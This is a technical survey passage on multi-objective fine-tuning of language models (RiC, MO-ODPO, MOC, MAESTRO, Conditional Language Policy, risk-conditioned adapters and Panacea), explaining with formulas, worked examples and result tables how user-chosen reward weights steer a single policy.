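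In the 2024 experiments, RiC achieved a better Pareto front than both Rewarded Soups and specialist models trained for five fixed weightings. RiC took 54 to 153 GPU hours, depending on the number of online rounds, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for the specialist models. On Reddit summaries, some of RiC's advantage may come from skipping the usual first round of fine-tuning, which the other two methods included. The base model was already faithful to the source, and that round made it less so.

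Later tests were less favourable. With compute roughly matched, Gupta and colleagues found that RiC spread its scores early in training and then stopped improving. This is unsurprising, because RiC imitates responses with the stated scores and never directly trains the model to raise them. RiC also lost its compute advantage in Lee and colleagues' comparison, where it took 20.12 GPU hours, slightly more than a two-objective soup.

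### Relative weights: MO-ODPO

Gupta and colleagues put λ itself in the prompt, in a short header that lists each objective with its weight. Their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), draws a random λ for each training prompt and samples two responses. The reward models score both responses without the weights in their input. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one, and an ordinary DPO step on the pair then updates the policy.

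Suppose a detailed response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, while a cautious response B scores 0.5 and 0.7. A has the higher weighted score when helpfulness is weighted at 0.8 (0.76 to 0.54), but B does when it is weighted at 0.2 (0.66 to 0.34). Training therefore makes A more likely after one header and B more likely after the other, which the policy can only achieve by using the header.

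Like any weighted sum, these totals depend on the units of the rewards. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale every reward linearly to roughly 0 to 1, so MO-ODPO, like RiC, requires each reward's original range in advance.

The MO-ODPO paper tested the method with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, on assistant responses and Reddit summaries. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and reinforcement learning with the same prompt header. Averaging the parameters of specialist models trained with online DPO gave higher scores on each single reward, but poorer trade-offs between them. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, MO-ODPO also beat each baseline, by margins of 3 to 15%. The narrowest margin was against reinforcement learning with the same header, which suggests that the prompt conditioning accounts for a good part of the gain over averaging.

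Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the spread in scores. They trained Llama 2 7B with MO-ODPO using LoRA, rescaled the rewards as the method requires, and tried several learning rates, KL coefficients and distributions of λ. The scores stayed close together whatever the weighting, and training for more epochs raised them slightly but did not spread them out.

They explain that if response A beats response B on both objectives, A wins under every λ, so the policy learns nothing about the header from that pair. The method therefore needs a starting model that already produces some responses that are more helpful and others that are more harmless. Gupta and colleagues used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all its parameters. Lee and colleagues conclude that the spread depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and they attribute the failure to their setting.

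That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the starting model. LoRA and Llama 2 7B can't be the whole obstacle, because MAESTRO's front spread out with the same model and adapter settings. One difference is that MO-ODPO's loss uses only which response won, so a weighted sum of 0.76 against 0.54 has the same effect as 0.76 against 0.75.

### MOC: a penalty for missing the stated weights

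A weighted sum gives a policy no direct reason to keep its scores in proportion to the weights. If one style of response has the highest weighted reward for most values of λ, the policy can use that style for most of them. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a penalty for the gap between the weights and the scores. He and colleagues published the method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in March 2026. The policy maximises

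$$c_1\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_iJ_i(\pi_\theta)\;-\;c_2\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R,\lambda)-\phi\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the list of mean rescaled rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference between that list and λ, and φ is a tolerance of 0.1. The coefficients c_1 and c_2 are non-negative and sum to 1. At each step, MOC sets them to the values that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In theory, this gives a direction that improves both terms whenever one exists. The exact calculation would require several backward passes through the model, so He and colleagues use an upper bound that needs only the rewards and other quantities that PPO already computes. Training a 7-billion-parameter model then fits on a single 48 GB GPU.

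The penalty compares a reward with a weight, so the two have to share a scale. MOC rescales each reward by

$$\frac{R_i-\text{mean}}{2\times\text{standard deviation}}+1$$

with the mean and standard deviation updated as training goes on. An average response therefore scores 1, and a response one standard deviation below average scores 0.5. This has an odd consequence. With λ = (0.5, 0.5), the penalty is smallest when both scores are one standard deviation below average, so by itself it would drag quality down. Its useful effect is to separate the objectives. If λ = (0.8, 0.2) and the rescaled scores are 1.1 and 0.9, the errors are 0.3 and 0.7, and the penalty pushes down mostly on the second score, which should matter less. Meanwhile the weighted reward pushes both scores up.

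An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, shows that MOC needs both terms. With eleven weightings there are 55 pairs to compare, and the last column counts the pairs whose trade-offs came out in the wrong order:

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and penalty | 10.905 | 1 of 55 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.334 | 12 of 55 |
| Penalty only | 1.869 | 27 of 55 |

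With the penalty alone, the order was no better than chance. The penalty seems to sharpen differences that the weighted reward has already created.

MOC trains only on the eleven evenly spaced weightings that researchers commonly use for testing. When He and colleagues tried random weightings in between, scores still followed the order of their weights in all four groups they tested, for both pairs of objectives. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was more than twice RiC's with the training weightings (14.176 to 6.692) but only 2 to 21% larger with the new ones. The hypervolumes from the two tests aren't directly comparable because the weightings differ, but the larger margin is clearly not a stable estimate of MOC's advantage. Control was also looser with three objectives. The rank correlation between each weight and its score averaged 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect order, compared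 with 0.33 for RiC.

### Which weightings to sample

MO-ODPO and MAESTRO draw λ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter a_i per objective, the concentration, and the average weight on objective i is a_i divided by the sum of all the concentrations. When the concentrations are equal, a value of 1 makes every weighting equally likely. Smaller values favour the extremes and larger ones favour balanced weightings. The effect is strong, as the figures for two objectives show:

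| Distribution of λ | Draws in which one objective gets more than 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Dir(0.5, 0.5) | 41% |
| Dir(1, 1) | 20% |
| Dir(5, 5) | 0.2% |

Gupta and colleagues found that the best concentration was 1.0 for the helpfulness and harmlessness task and 0.7 for the summary task. On the first task, low values produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the second, high values produced a policy with nearly the same scores at every λ.

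Lee and colleagues trained their own policy under the three distributions in the table, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. Dir(5, 5) was best for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair but worst for the humour and helpfulness pair. On the latter, the front collapsed under Dir(5, 5), and Dir(0.5, 0.5) recovered it. Both teams therefore found that balanced weightings help with harmlessness and helpfulness but can fail on another pair. Since they used different models and training algorithms, this is fairly good evidence that the right distribution depends on the objectives.

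A fixed distribution also allows the policy to neglect rare weightings. Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are difficult. Policy A has a weighted reward of 2.5 on the easy weightings and 0.5 on the difficult ones, while policy B has 2.0 and 1.0. Training on the average reward favours A, 2.30 to 1.90, although A does half as well as B on the difficult weightings.

### MAESTRO: an adversary that moves the distribution

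MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution while the policy trains. The prompt begins with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A short instruction follows, telling the model to give priority to objectives with higher weights and describing each objective in a line. The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim\mathrm{Dir}(a)}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,\lambda)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_iR_i(x,y)\Big]$$

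Training updates the policy parameters θ to raise the average weighted reward. It also updates the concentrations a = (a_1, …, a_m), which Lee and colleagues call the adversary, to lower that average by shifting the distribution toward weightings with poor results. Each concentration must stay between 0.001 and 100, so the distribution cannot shrink to a single λ. Training against only the worst weighting would not reward improvement on any other, and the target would jump whenever a different weighting became the worst.

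Each iteration starts with a small batch of n = 8 prompts. MAESTRO draws a weighting λ_j for each prompt from the current distribution, and the policy responds. To stop a reward with large numbers from dominating, the adversary uses each response's standing within the batch in place of its raw score:

$$\tilde R_{j,i}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\sigma\big(\tau(R_{j,i}-R_{k,i})\big),\qquad P_j=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_{j,i}\tilde R_{j,i}$$

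Here R_{j,i} is the raw score of response j on objective i, and P_j is the payoff. The sharpness τ is 1 by default. With a very large τ, the first formula gives the share of the other responses that response j beats. The concentrations then change by

$$a_i\leftarrow a_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(P_j-\bar P)\Big(\log\lambda_{j,i}-\psi(a_i)+\psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k a_k\big)\Big)$$

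where $\bar P$ is the mean payoff, η is the step size (0.1 for two objectives) and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The difference ψ(a_i) − ψ(Σa_k) is the average value of log λ_i under the current distribution, so the large bracket is positive when a draw gave objective i more weight than usual. If such draws had low payoffs, g_i is negative and a_i rises. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every concentration positive.

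For a worked example, take a batch of three, with a = (1, 1) and the objectives in the order harmlessness, helpfulness:

| λ | Raw scores | Batch-relative scores | Payoff | Payoff minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (2, −1) | (0.917, 0.158) | 0.841 | +0.139 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.425, 0.425) | 0.425 | −0.277 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (−1, 2) | (0.158, 0.917) | 0.841 | +0.139 |

The first response beats the others on harmlessness by 2 and 3 points. Since σ(2) = 0.881 and σ(3) = 0.953, its batch-relative score is their average, 0.917. At a = (1, 1) the large bracket equals log λ_i + 1, which for harmlessness gives 0.895, 0.307 and −1.303 in the three rows. So

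$$g_1=\tfrac13\big(0.139\times0.895-0.277\times0.307-0.139\times1.303\big)\approx-0.047$$

and a_1 rises from 1 to e^{0.0047}, or about 1.005. The example is symmetrical, so a_2 rises by the same amount, and the distribution shifts slightly toward balanced weightings, where the payoff was lowest. The steps are small. At this rate, moving from (1, 1) to (5, 5) would take about 340 of them, while one pass through the 30,000 training prompts of BeaverTails, the other assistant dataset that Lee and colleagues used, takes about 470 iterations.

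A low payoff doesn't always mean that the policy has room to improve. The middle response in the example could be the best compromise available and still have the lowest payoff, because it doesn't score highest in the batch on either objective. The best achievable weighted reward is a convex function of λ, so even a perfect policy tends to have lower values between the extremes. On BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues found much higher weighted rewards at the two ends than near the centre. A push toward the centre is consistent with Dir(5, 5) being the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness, but harder to reconcile with Dir(5, 5) being the worst for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic motivated by the minimax objective, not an exact gradient of it.

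### The policy update

After each change to the concentrations, MAESTRO draws new weightings for 64 prompts and trains the policy on the responses with PPO. PPO makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. The expectation comes from a value head, a small output layer that predicts the reward. MAESTRO has a separate value head for each objective, so each response has an advantage Â_i for every objective, and the policy trains on the weighted sum

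$$\hat A=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\hat A_i$$

Suppose a response scores 0.5 higher than predicted on harmlessness and 1.0 lower on helpfulness. With λ = (0.8, 0.2), the weighted advantage is +0.2, so training makes the response more likely. With λ = (0.2, 0.8), it is −0.7, so training makes the response less likely. Unlike in MO-ODPO, the size of the difference matters. The policy trains on the raw rewards, since only the adversary uses the batch-relative scores.

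The KL penalty may constrain a conditioned policy more than it constrains a specialist. A specialist trains on the full reward for its objective, whereas a conditioned policy that ignored λ would train on each reward with an average weight of only 1/m, under the same penalty. Lee and colleagues calculate that dividing β by m would restore the balance in that case. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 for two objectives improved the front, but those runs also let the policy move further from the reference model, so the lower β may not explain all of the gain.

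### Ablations and the transfer test

On HH-RLHF, the adversary's advantage over the three fixed distributions depended on the pair of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same span as Dir(5, 5) with a somewhat better trade-off at every point. The gain was much larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the whole front. Lee and colleagues tried only three, all symmetrical, so a better fixed distribution may exist for that pair, but without the adversary, a developer would have to search for it.

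Other parts of the method mattered less. Replacing the batch-relative scores with rewards rescaled by their known ranges, or varying τ from 0.5 to 5, hardly changed the fronts. The main benefit of the batch-relative scores is that nobody has to know the ranges. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt did more harm, especially for humour and helpfulness, where the policy no longer reached the extremes. In Lee and colleagues' own comparison, which a later section covers, the full method had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives.

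Lee and colleagues used a transfer test to check whether the policy had learned to follow weights in general. They changed only the prefix of a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, so that the prompt gave weights for humour and helpfulness. They also ran the test in the other direction. In both cases the policy covered most of a front on the new pair, with a span 4 to 5 times that of the starting model under the same prompts. The starting model's responses barely changed with the weights, so putting weights in the prompt is not enough without training.

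Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference and does not just learn a mapping for the training objectives. Their test supports a narrower claim, because helpfulness appears in both pairs and only one objective was new each time. The two pairs also pose a similar trade-off, since the helpfulness reward favours long, detailed answers, while refusals and casual jokes both tend to be short. A harder test would use a pair that shares no objective with the training pair.

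Even a well-trained policy can't respond to λ when there is no trade-off between the rewards. When Lee and colleagues paired faithfulness with a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's responses were nearly identical at every weighting. Specialists trained separately for each λ also differed only slightly, so the lack of variation came mostly from the rewards, not the prompt.

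## Training the averaged parameters together: Conditional Language Policy

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google, 2024) combines the parameter averaging of a rewarded soup with a prompt-conditioned policy's training under many weightings. A rewarded soup lets λ change the network itself, but its mixtures are never trained, while a prompt-conditioned policy receives λ only as text. Conditional Language Policy (CLP) keeps one copy of the chosen parameters for each objective and averages the copies in the proportions λ at every training step, so the model that generates the responses and receives the rewards is already a mixture.

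### One step of training

Before training, the developer picks a set S of parameters that should depend on λ and makes m copies of it. Every copy starts with the reference model's values, so at first the average equals the reference model for any λ. Training also updates the parameters outside S, but all weightings share a single copy of them.

Each training step draws a batch of prompts and a random λ. CLP averages the copies into one ordinary network, which generates the responses. The reward functions score these responses, and CLP updates the parameters to raise the usual weighted reward minus the KL penalty. CLP multiplies the reward by 1 − κ and the penalty by κ, where κ is the KL strength, between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to setting β = κ/(1 − κ), so κ and β are nearly equal when κ is small.

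The gradient then passes back through the average, so copy i receives λ_i g, where g is the gradient for the averaged parameters. Suppose one step uses λ = (0.8, 0.2) and produces the gradient g_A, and another uses (0.2, 0.8) and produces g_B. With plain gradient steps, the first copy moves in proportion to 0.8g_A + 0.2g_B and the second in proportion to 0.2g_A + 0.8g_B. The difference is 0.6(g_A − g_B), so the copies move apart only where the two gradients differ, and both learn what the gradients have in common. In a soup, by contrast, each specialist learns only from its own reward.

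### KL strength as a second setting

A user may also want to choose how far the model moves from the reference model, for example because the reward models are unreliable. CLP can draw κ at random along with λ and mix some of the reference parameters back in:

$$\theta_S(\lambda,\kappa)=(1-\mu)\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\theta_S^{(i)}+\mu\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref},S},\qquad \mu=\frac{\kappa-\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa\,(1-\kappa_{\min})}$$

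Here κ_min is the lowest available KL strength. The reference model's share μ rises nonlinearly from 0 at κ_min to 1 at κ = 1. With κ_min = 0.01, for example, μ is already 0.51 at κ = 0.02 and 0.91 at κ = 0.1.

The reason lies in the ideal policy, whose log-probabilities are those of the reference model plus the reward times (1 − κ)/κ, up to a constant. That factor is 99 at κ = 0.01 and 49 at κ = 0.02, so doubling κ roughly halves the influence of the reward, as does an even blend of log-probabilities. The rule is not guaranteed to carry over to parameters, but in tests by Wang and colleagues it steered better than setting μ = κ.

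In tests with a single reward, the versions of CLP that copied all the parameters, or only those in the attention layers, moved smoothly from the reference model to the fully trained one. Their results were close to those of Decoding-time Realignment, an earlier method that blends the outputs of two networks at every token. That method takes about twice as long to generate text because it runs both networks, while CLP averages the parameters once and then runs a single network.

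### Which parameters to copy

CLP stores m|S| + |rest| parameters, where |S| is the number of parameters in the copied set and |rest| is the number outside it. Wang and colleagues compared three choices of S: all the parameters, the attention layers, and the last layer alone. The attention layers combine information from different tokens, and the last layer turns the network's internal state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

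The attention-only version needed about 20% of the full version's extra memory. For three objectives and a model of 220 million parameters, the full version stores 660 million parameters. If the attention parameters make up a fifth of the model, the attention-only version stores three copies of those 44 million parameters and one copy of the other 176 million, for a total of 308 million. The attention-only version steered nearly as well as the full version, while the last-layer version steered poorly. For a given text, the last-layer version computes the same internal state for every λ, so λ can change only how that state is converted into token scores.

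These are full copies of weight matrices, not low-rank adapters. All their entries are trainable, and so are the shared parameters. Even the attention-only version therefore trains more parameters than ordinary full fine-tuning, and the full version of a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives would train 14 billion.

The averaging rule also works when each objective has an adapter instead of a full copy of the weights. Suppose objective i's copy of a weight matrix is W_0 + (α/r)B_iA_i, with W_0 frozen. Because the averaging coefficients sum to 1, averaging the copies leaves W_0 unchanged and mixes only the adapters, which gives the same W(λ) as a soup of adapters. Joint training works as before. If W_0 is also the reference model, the KL setting becomes simpler, because mixing W_0 back in just multiplies the adapter term by 1 − μ. Wang and colleagues describe Panacea, which writes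 λ into an adapter's singular values, as an instance of their framework. Karouzos and Aletras later trained one low-rank adapter per objective under changing mixtures.

### Experiments on news and Reddit summaries

In the main experiments, the policies were 220-million-parameter models from Google's T5 family, and the task was to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. The first reward, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The second came from an entailment model, which estimates whether the article supports the summary, and the third from a model of general summary quality. ROUGE and the quality model tend to give higher scores to long, descriptive summaries, whereas the entailment model gives higher scores to short ones.

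For an article about the Super Bowl, the full version wrote "The Super Bowl has attracted a huge audience" when entailment had a weight of 0.8 and ROUGE 0.2. With the weights reversed, it gave the audience as 120.8 million viewers. A prompt-conditioned policy wrote the same sentence at both weightings and at equal weights. The attention-only version also added detail as the weight on ROUGE rose, but it incorrectly gave the audience as more than 12 million.

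Every method had 30,000 training steps in total. Rewarded Soups split them between its specialists, so each got 15,000 steps with two rewards and 10,000 with three. With two rewards, CLP and prompting mostly dominated Rewarded Soups. The full and attention-only versions of CLP had wide, evenly spaced fronts, while the scores of the last-layer version and the prompt-conditioned policy bunched together.

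With three rewards, Wang and colleagues compared the methods by weighted reward minus the KL penalty at thirteen weightings. Rewarded Soups scored highest when all the weight was on one reward, because the soup is then the specialist for that reward. The full version of CLP consistently scored highest at the weightings in between, and the attention-only version was competitive with it. Specialists are therefore the better choice for a developer whose users only want one reward optimized. The paper plots the fronts without reporting hypervolumes, so it is hard to say how large CLP's advantage was.

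The pattern held in larger runs on Reddit posts, which used 3-billion-parameter policies and 11-billion-parameter reward models. Wang and colleagues repeated these runs with Dirichlet concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Lower values, which favour extreme weightings, tended to widen the fronts but sometimes made them slightly worse. On XSum, lowering the concentration from 1.0 to 0.3 made little difference to CLP but affected prompting much more.

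They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge summaries of 2,000 XSum articles, written by policies of 770 million parameters. It compared two methods on conciseness when entailment had a weight of 0.8, and on quality when the quality reward did. To win on an article, a method had to do better on one question and at least tie on the other. The table gives CLP's lead in win rate:

| Parameters copied | Lead over prompting | Lead over Rewarded Soups |
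|---|---|---|
| All | 11.6% | 4.9% |
| Attention layers | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Last layer | about even | −3.1% |

The full version could in principle match the attention-only version by keeping its copies of the non-attention parameters identical. Its lower win rate must come from training or noise in the judging, so these results don't settle which version is better. Wang and colleagues did not use human judges.

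The comparison with prompting may depend on scale. For entailment against quality, the prompt-conditioned policy collapsed to a single point with 60 million parameters but spread out much better with 770 million. Prompting also took longer to train. The full and attention-only versions of CLP were steerable after 10,000 steps, while prompting took about 60,000 and was still behind the full version at 90,000. All the summaries in a batch shared one λ so that CLP didn't have to average its parameters separately for each example. Prompting doesn't need this restriction and may have done better without it. The prompt format was carefully chosen, though, with each weight repeated five times because repetition helped.

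Adding the reward weights to the prompt as well as to the parameters helped the full version of CLP slightly when the two rewards were entailment and ROUGE, but made little difference when they were entailment and quality. Karouzos and Aletras retested CLP on much larger models in 2026, but they used only the prompt-conditioned variant, so their results provide little evidence about the averaged copies.

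### When separate training is enough

Wang and colleagues also analysed when it is enough to train the specialists separately. Their proof covers a close relative of parameter averaging, which mixes the specialists' output probabilities instead of their weights. With a KL penalty, the log-probabilities of the ideal policy $\pi^*_\lambda$ depend linearly on the weighted reward, as above. Since the weights sum to 1, they are the λ-weighted average of the log-probabilities of the ideal specialists $\pi^*_i$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the response. So

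$$\pi^*_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^m\pi^*_i(y|x)^{\lambda_i}$$

Given perfect specialists, mixing their log-probabilities produces the ideal policy for every λ, without any further training.

Real specialists fall short of the optimum by some amount ε. For two objectives, the theorem limits the mixture's shortfall to ε times a factor that grows with

$$\lambda_1C_1^{\lambda_2}+\lambda_2C_2^{\lambda_1}$$

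where C_1 is the largest value of π_2(y|x)/π_1(y|x) over all responses and C_2 is the largest value of the reverse ratio. At equal weights, this expression is 2 if both ratios are 4, and 100 if both are 10,000. If one specialist never writes a response that the other might write, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The factor also grows as the least likely response becomes rarer. Language models give most possible responses a minuscule probability, so the bound is far too loose to predict the performance of a real one. It is more useful as a condition: mixing is safe when each specialist gives reasonable probability to the other's responses.

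A small example shows what can happen otherwise. There is one prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | R_1 | R_2 | Weighted reward at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

C is the best response whenever both weights are below 0.75, which covers half of all weightings. Without a KL penalty, the R_1 specialist always writes A and the R_2 specialist always writes B. Mixing their probabilities cannot produce C, because neither ever writes it. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, parameter averaging also failed on this problem, while CLP learned the right response.

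The failure is consistent with the formula for perfect specialists, which holds for any KL penalty above zero, because it is difficult to get the specialists close enough to perfect. At κ = 0.01, with a reference model that chooses evenly among the three responses, the ideal R_1 specialist writes C about once in 56 billion responses. The mixture is correct only if the specialist has learned that tiny probability accurately, but ordinary training would almost never produce C once the specialist had settled on A.

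Joint training avoids this because the half-and-half mixture starts out writing C a third of the time, and the reward then makes C more likely. The two copies could end up with scores of (8, 0, 6) and (0, 8, 6) for A, B and C. Used alone, the first copy would write A 88% of the time and the second would write B 88% of the time, but their average, (4, 4, 6), would write C 79% of the time.

In practice, C might be an answer that helps with the safe part of a request and leaves out the dangerous details. Specialists fine-tuned from the same assistant probably still write such answers fairly often, so averaging should fail less completely than it does here.

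### Conditioning on risk instead of weights

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) applies the CLP design to a single reward, using low-rank adapters on a frozen base model. The user chooses how much the worst responses should count, whereas training on the average reward allows many very safe responses to make up for a rare but seriously harmful one.

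The measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean reward of the worst fraction q of responses. If five responses to a prompt score 10, 9, 8, 7 and −4, the ordinary mean is 6. At q = 0.4 only the worst two count, and CVaR is 1.5. At q = 0.2 it is −4. For training, Liu and colleagues used an equivalent form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(R)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\eta-R)\big]\Big\}$$

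In the example with q = 0.4, the best threshold η is 7. Only the last response falls below it, by 11 points, so the average shortfall is 2.2 and the result is 7 − 2.2/0.4 = 1.5. A small network predicts η for each prompt and risk level. All responses above the threshold count the same, and those below it count less the further they fall short.

The policy mixes K = 5 adapters of rank 8:

$$W(q)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k(q)\,B_kA_k$$

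CLP uses the user's reward weights directly as the mixing proportions. A risk level q is a single number, and its effect on the objective is far from linear, so a second small network learns to map q to the proportions m_k(q).

Liu and colleagues trained the policy at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table gives CVaR for harmlessness with Pythia-70M, an open model of 70 million parameters. The standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.2:

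| Method | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each q | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Conditioned policy, K = 5 | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| One model trained at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Conditioned policy, K = 1 | 7.34 | 8.21 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| Mixed outputs of the two nearest models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |

The conditioned policy performed about as well as separately trained models, and the same was true with Llama 3.1 8B. Mixing the outputs of separate models did worse. Liu and colleagues explain this with an example similar to the one above. If a cautious model and a permissive one each write a balanced answer 1% of the time, an even mixture of the two writes one only about 5% of the time.

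With K = 1, the single adapter always has a proportion of 1, so q has no effect. The gap between that row and the K = 5 row therefore shows the benefit of letting the adapter depend on q. Going from 5 adapters to 16 raised the average by only 0.4%. Adapting the attention layers was slightly better than adapting the last layer, a much smaller difference than in CLP. It also added fewer parameters at this size, 0.74 million against 2.03 million.

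However, the model trained only at q = 0.1 nearly matched the conditioned policy at every level, so on this task a user would lose almost nothing by always choosing the most cautious setting. The setting does change the model's behaviour, as the mean score of the worst fifth of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12 when q rose from 0.16 to 0.46. But the experiment scored only harmlessness and not helpfulness, which is the main reason anyone would choose a less cautious setting.

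## Writing the weights in as singular values: Panacea

CLP stores a separate copy of its chosen parameters for every objective. Panacea, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses one adapter for all the objectives. It is an SVD-LoRA adapter, and the preference vector λ goes directly into its diagonal matrix. Each adapted weight matrix becomes

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\;s\lambda_1,\dots,s\lambda_m)$$

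The first k entries of Σ are learned singular values that are the same for every user. The last m entries are the user's weights multiplied by s, a scale learned separately for each weight matrix. U and V each have k + m columns. All the experiments used k = 8.

For example, if s = 0.5 and λ = (0.8, 0.2), the last two entries are 0.4 and 0.1. If the user switches to (0.3, 0.7), they become 0.15 and 0.35, and nothing else in the matrix changes.

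The scale is necessary because the learned singular values are tiny. Zhong and colleagues found that they commonly lay between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would be 50 to 50,000 times as large and would dominate them. The scale s is therefore probably much smaller than 0.5. The singular values also differ in size from one matrix to the next, so a single scale for the whole network would not work.

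### One training step and one change of λ

At the start, U and V contain small random numbers, while the singular values and s are all zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the base model and λ has no effect. The first update changes only the singular values and s, because the gradients for U and V are multiplied by those zeros. After that, all the adapter's parameters train together.

Training with RLHF works as it does for other conditioned policies. At each step, the developer draws a random λ, copies it into every adapted matrix, and has the model respond with it. The optimiser then adjusts U, V, the k singular values and s to raise the weighted reward, but not λ, which is an input. With DPO or supervised fine-tuning, each objective has its own dataset, and each step uses the weighted sum of the objectives.

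One column of U becomes the helpfulness column only during training, because λ_1 sets both the strength of that column and the weight of the helpfulness reward. The column's gradient is proportional to sλ_1, so it learns most from the steps where helpfulness has the most weight. At λ = (1, 0), the harmlessness column gets no gradient. Zhong and colleagues sampled extreme weightings like this one more often than the others, to push each column toward its own objective.

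Changing λ after training means overwriting m numbers in each adapted matrix. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 of these matrices, so with two objectives the change overwrites 448 numbers. Zhong and colleagues' published code uses one λ for the whole model. But it keeps the adapter separate from W_0, and λ multiplies only a few intermediate values in the adapter, so a small change to the code would let each request in a batch have its own λ.

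### Parameter count

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with k = 8 and m = 2, U and V have 40,960 entries each. Adding the eight singular values and s gives 81,929 trainable parameters, about 0.5% of the number in the original matrix. Each further objective adds one column to U and one to V, for a total of 8,192 parameters.

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues gave each Rewarded Soups specialist an adapter of rank k + 1 = 9:

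| Objectives | Panacea | One rank-9 specialist per objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81,929 | 147,474 |
| 10 | 147,465 | 737,370 |

With ten objectives, Panacea needs about as many parameters per matrix as a soup needs with two.

### One direction per objective

Writing the product as a sum shows what λ can and cannot change:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j u_jv_j^{\top}}_{\text{the same for every }\lambda}+\underbrace{s\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^{\top}}_{\text{set by }\lambda}$$

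Each objective has one rank-one term in each matrix, and the user's weight for that objective sets only the term's strength. It can't change which feature of the input the term responds to or the direction the term adds to the output.

The weights also change linearly with λ. With s = 0.5, going from λ = (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) subtracts 0.3 of the first objective's term and adds 0.3 of the second's, and (0.5, 0.5) is exactly halfway. The model at any λ is therefore the average of Panacea's models at (1, 0) and (0, 1), weighted by λ. This makes Panacea a form of parameter averaging, which is why Wang and colleagues could count it as an instance of CLP. Unlike in a rewarded soup, the two end models share most of their adapter, and training covers the mixtures. In each matrix, the end models differ by an update of rank 2 at most, while two separately trained rank-9 specialists can differ by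 an update of rank 18.

The model's behaviour need not change linearly, since the network applies 224 of these matrices with non-linear functions in between. Still, one direction per objective is a tight restriction. PARM and Pareto Merging, covered in the next section, loosen it by replacing the diagonal with a small full matrix.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Besides the weighted sum, Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its target:

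$$\max_\theta\;\min_{1\le i\le m}\;\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi_\theta)-z_i\big)$$

Here z is the ideal point, which gives for each objective a score at least as high as any policy can achieve. Every term is therefore zero or negative, and the rule picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

Suppose there are only three policies to choose from. The table uses the ideal point (1, 1) and λ = (0.5, 0.5):

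| Policy | Scores | Weighted sum | Weighted shortfalls | Tchebycheff value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 and −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 and 0 | −0.5 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.3 and −0.3 | −0.3 |

C never has the highest weighted sum. It scores 0.4 whatever the weights, while either A or B scores at least 0.5 because one of the two weights is always at least 0.5. Tchebycheff scalarisation, however, selects C whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

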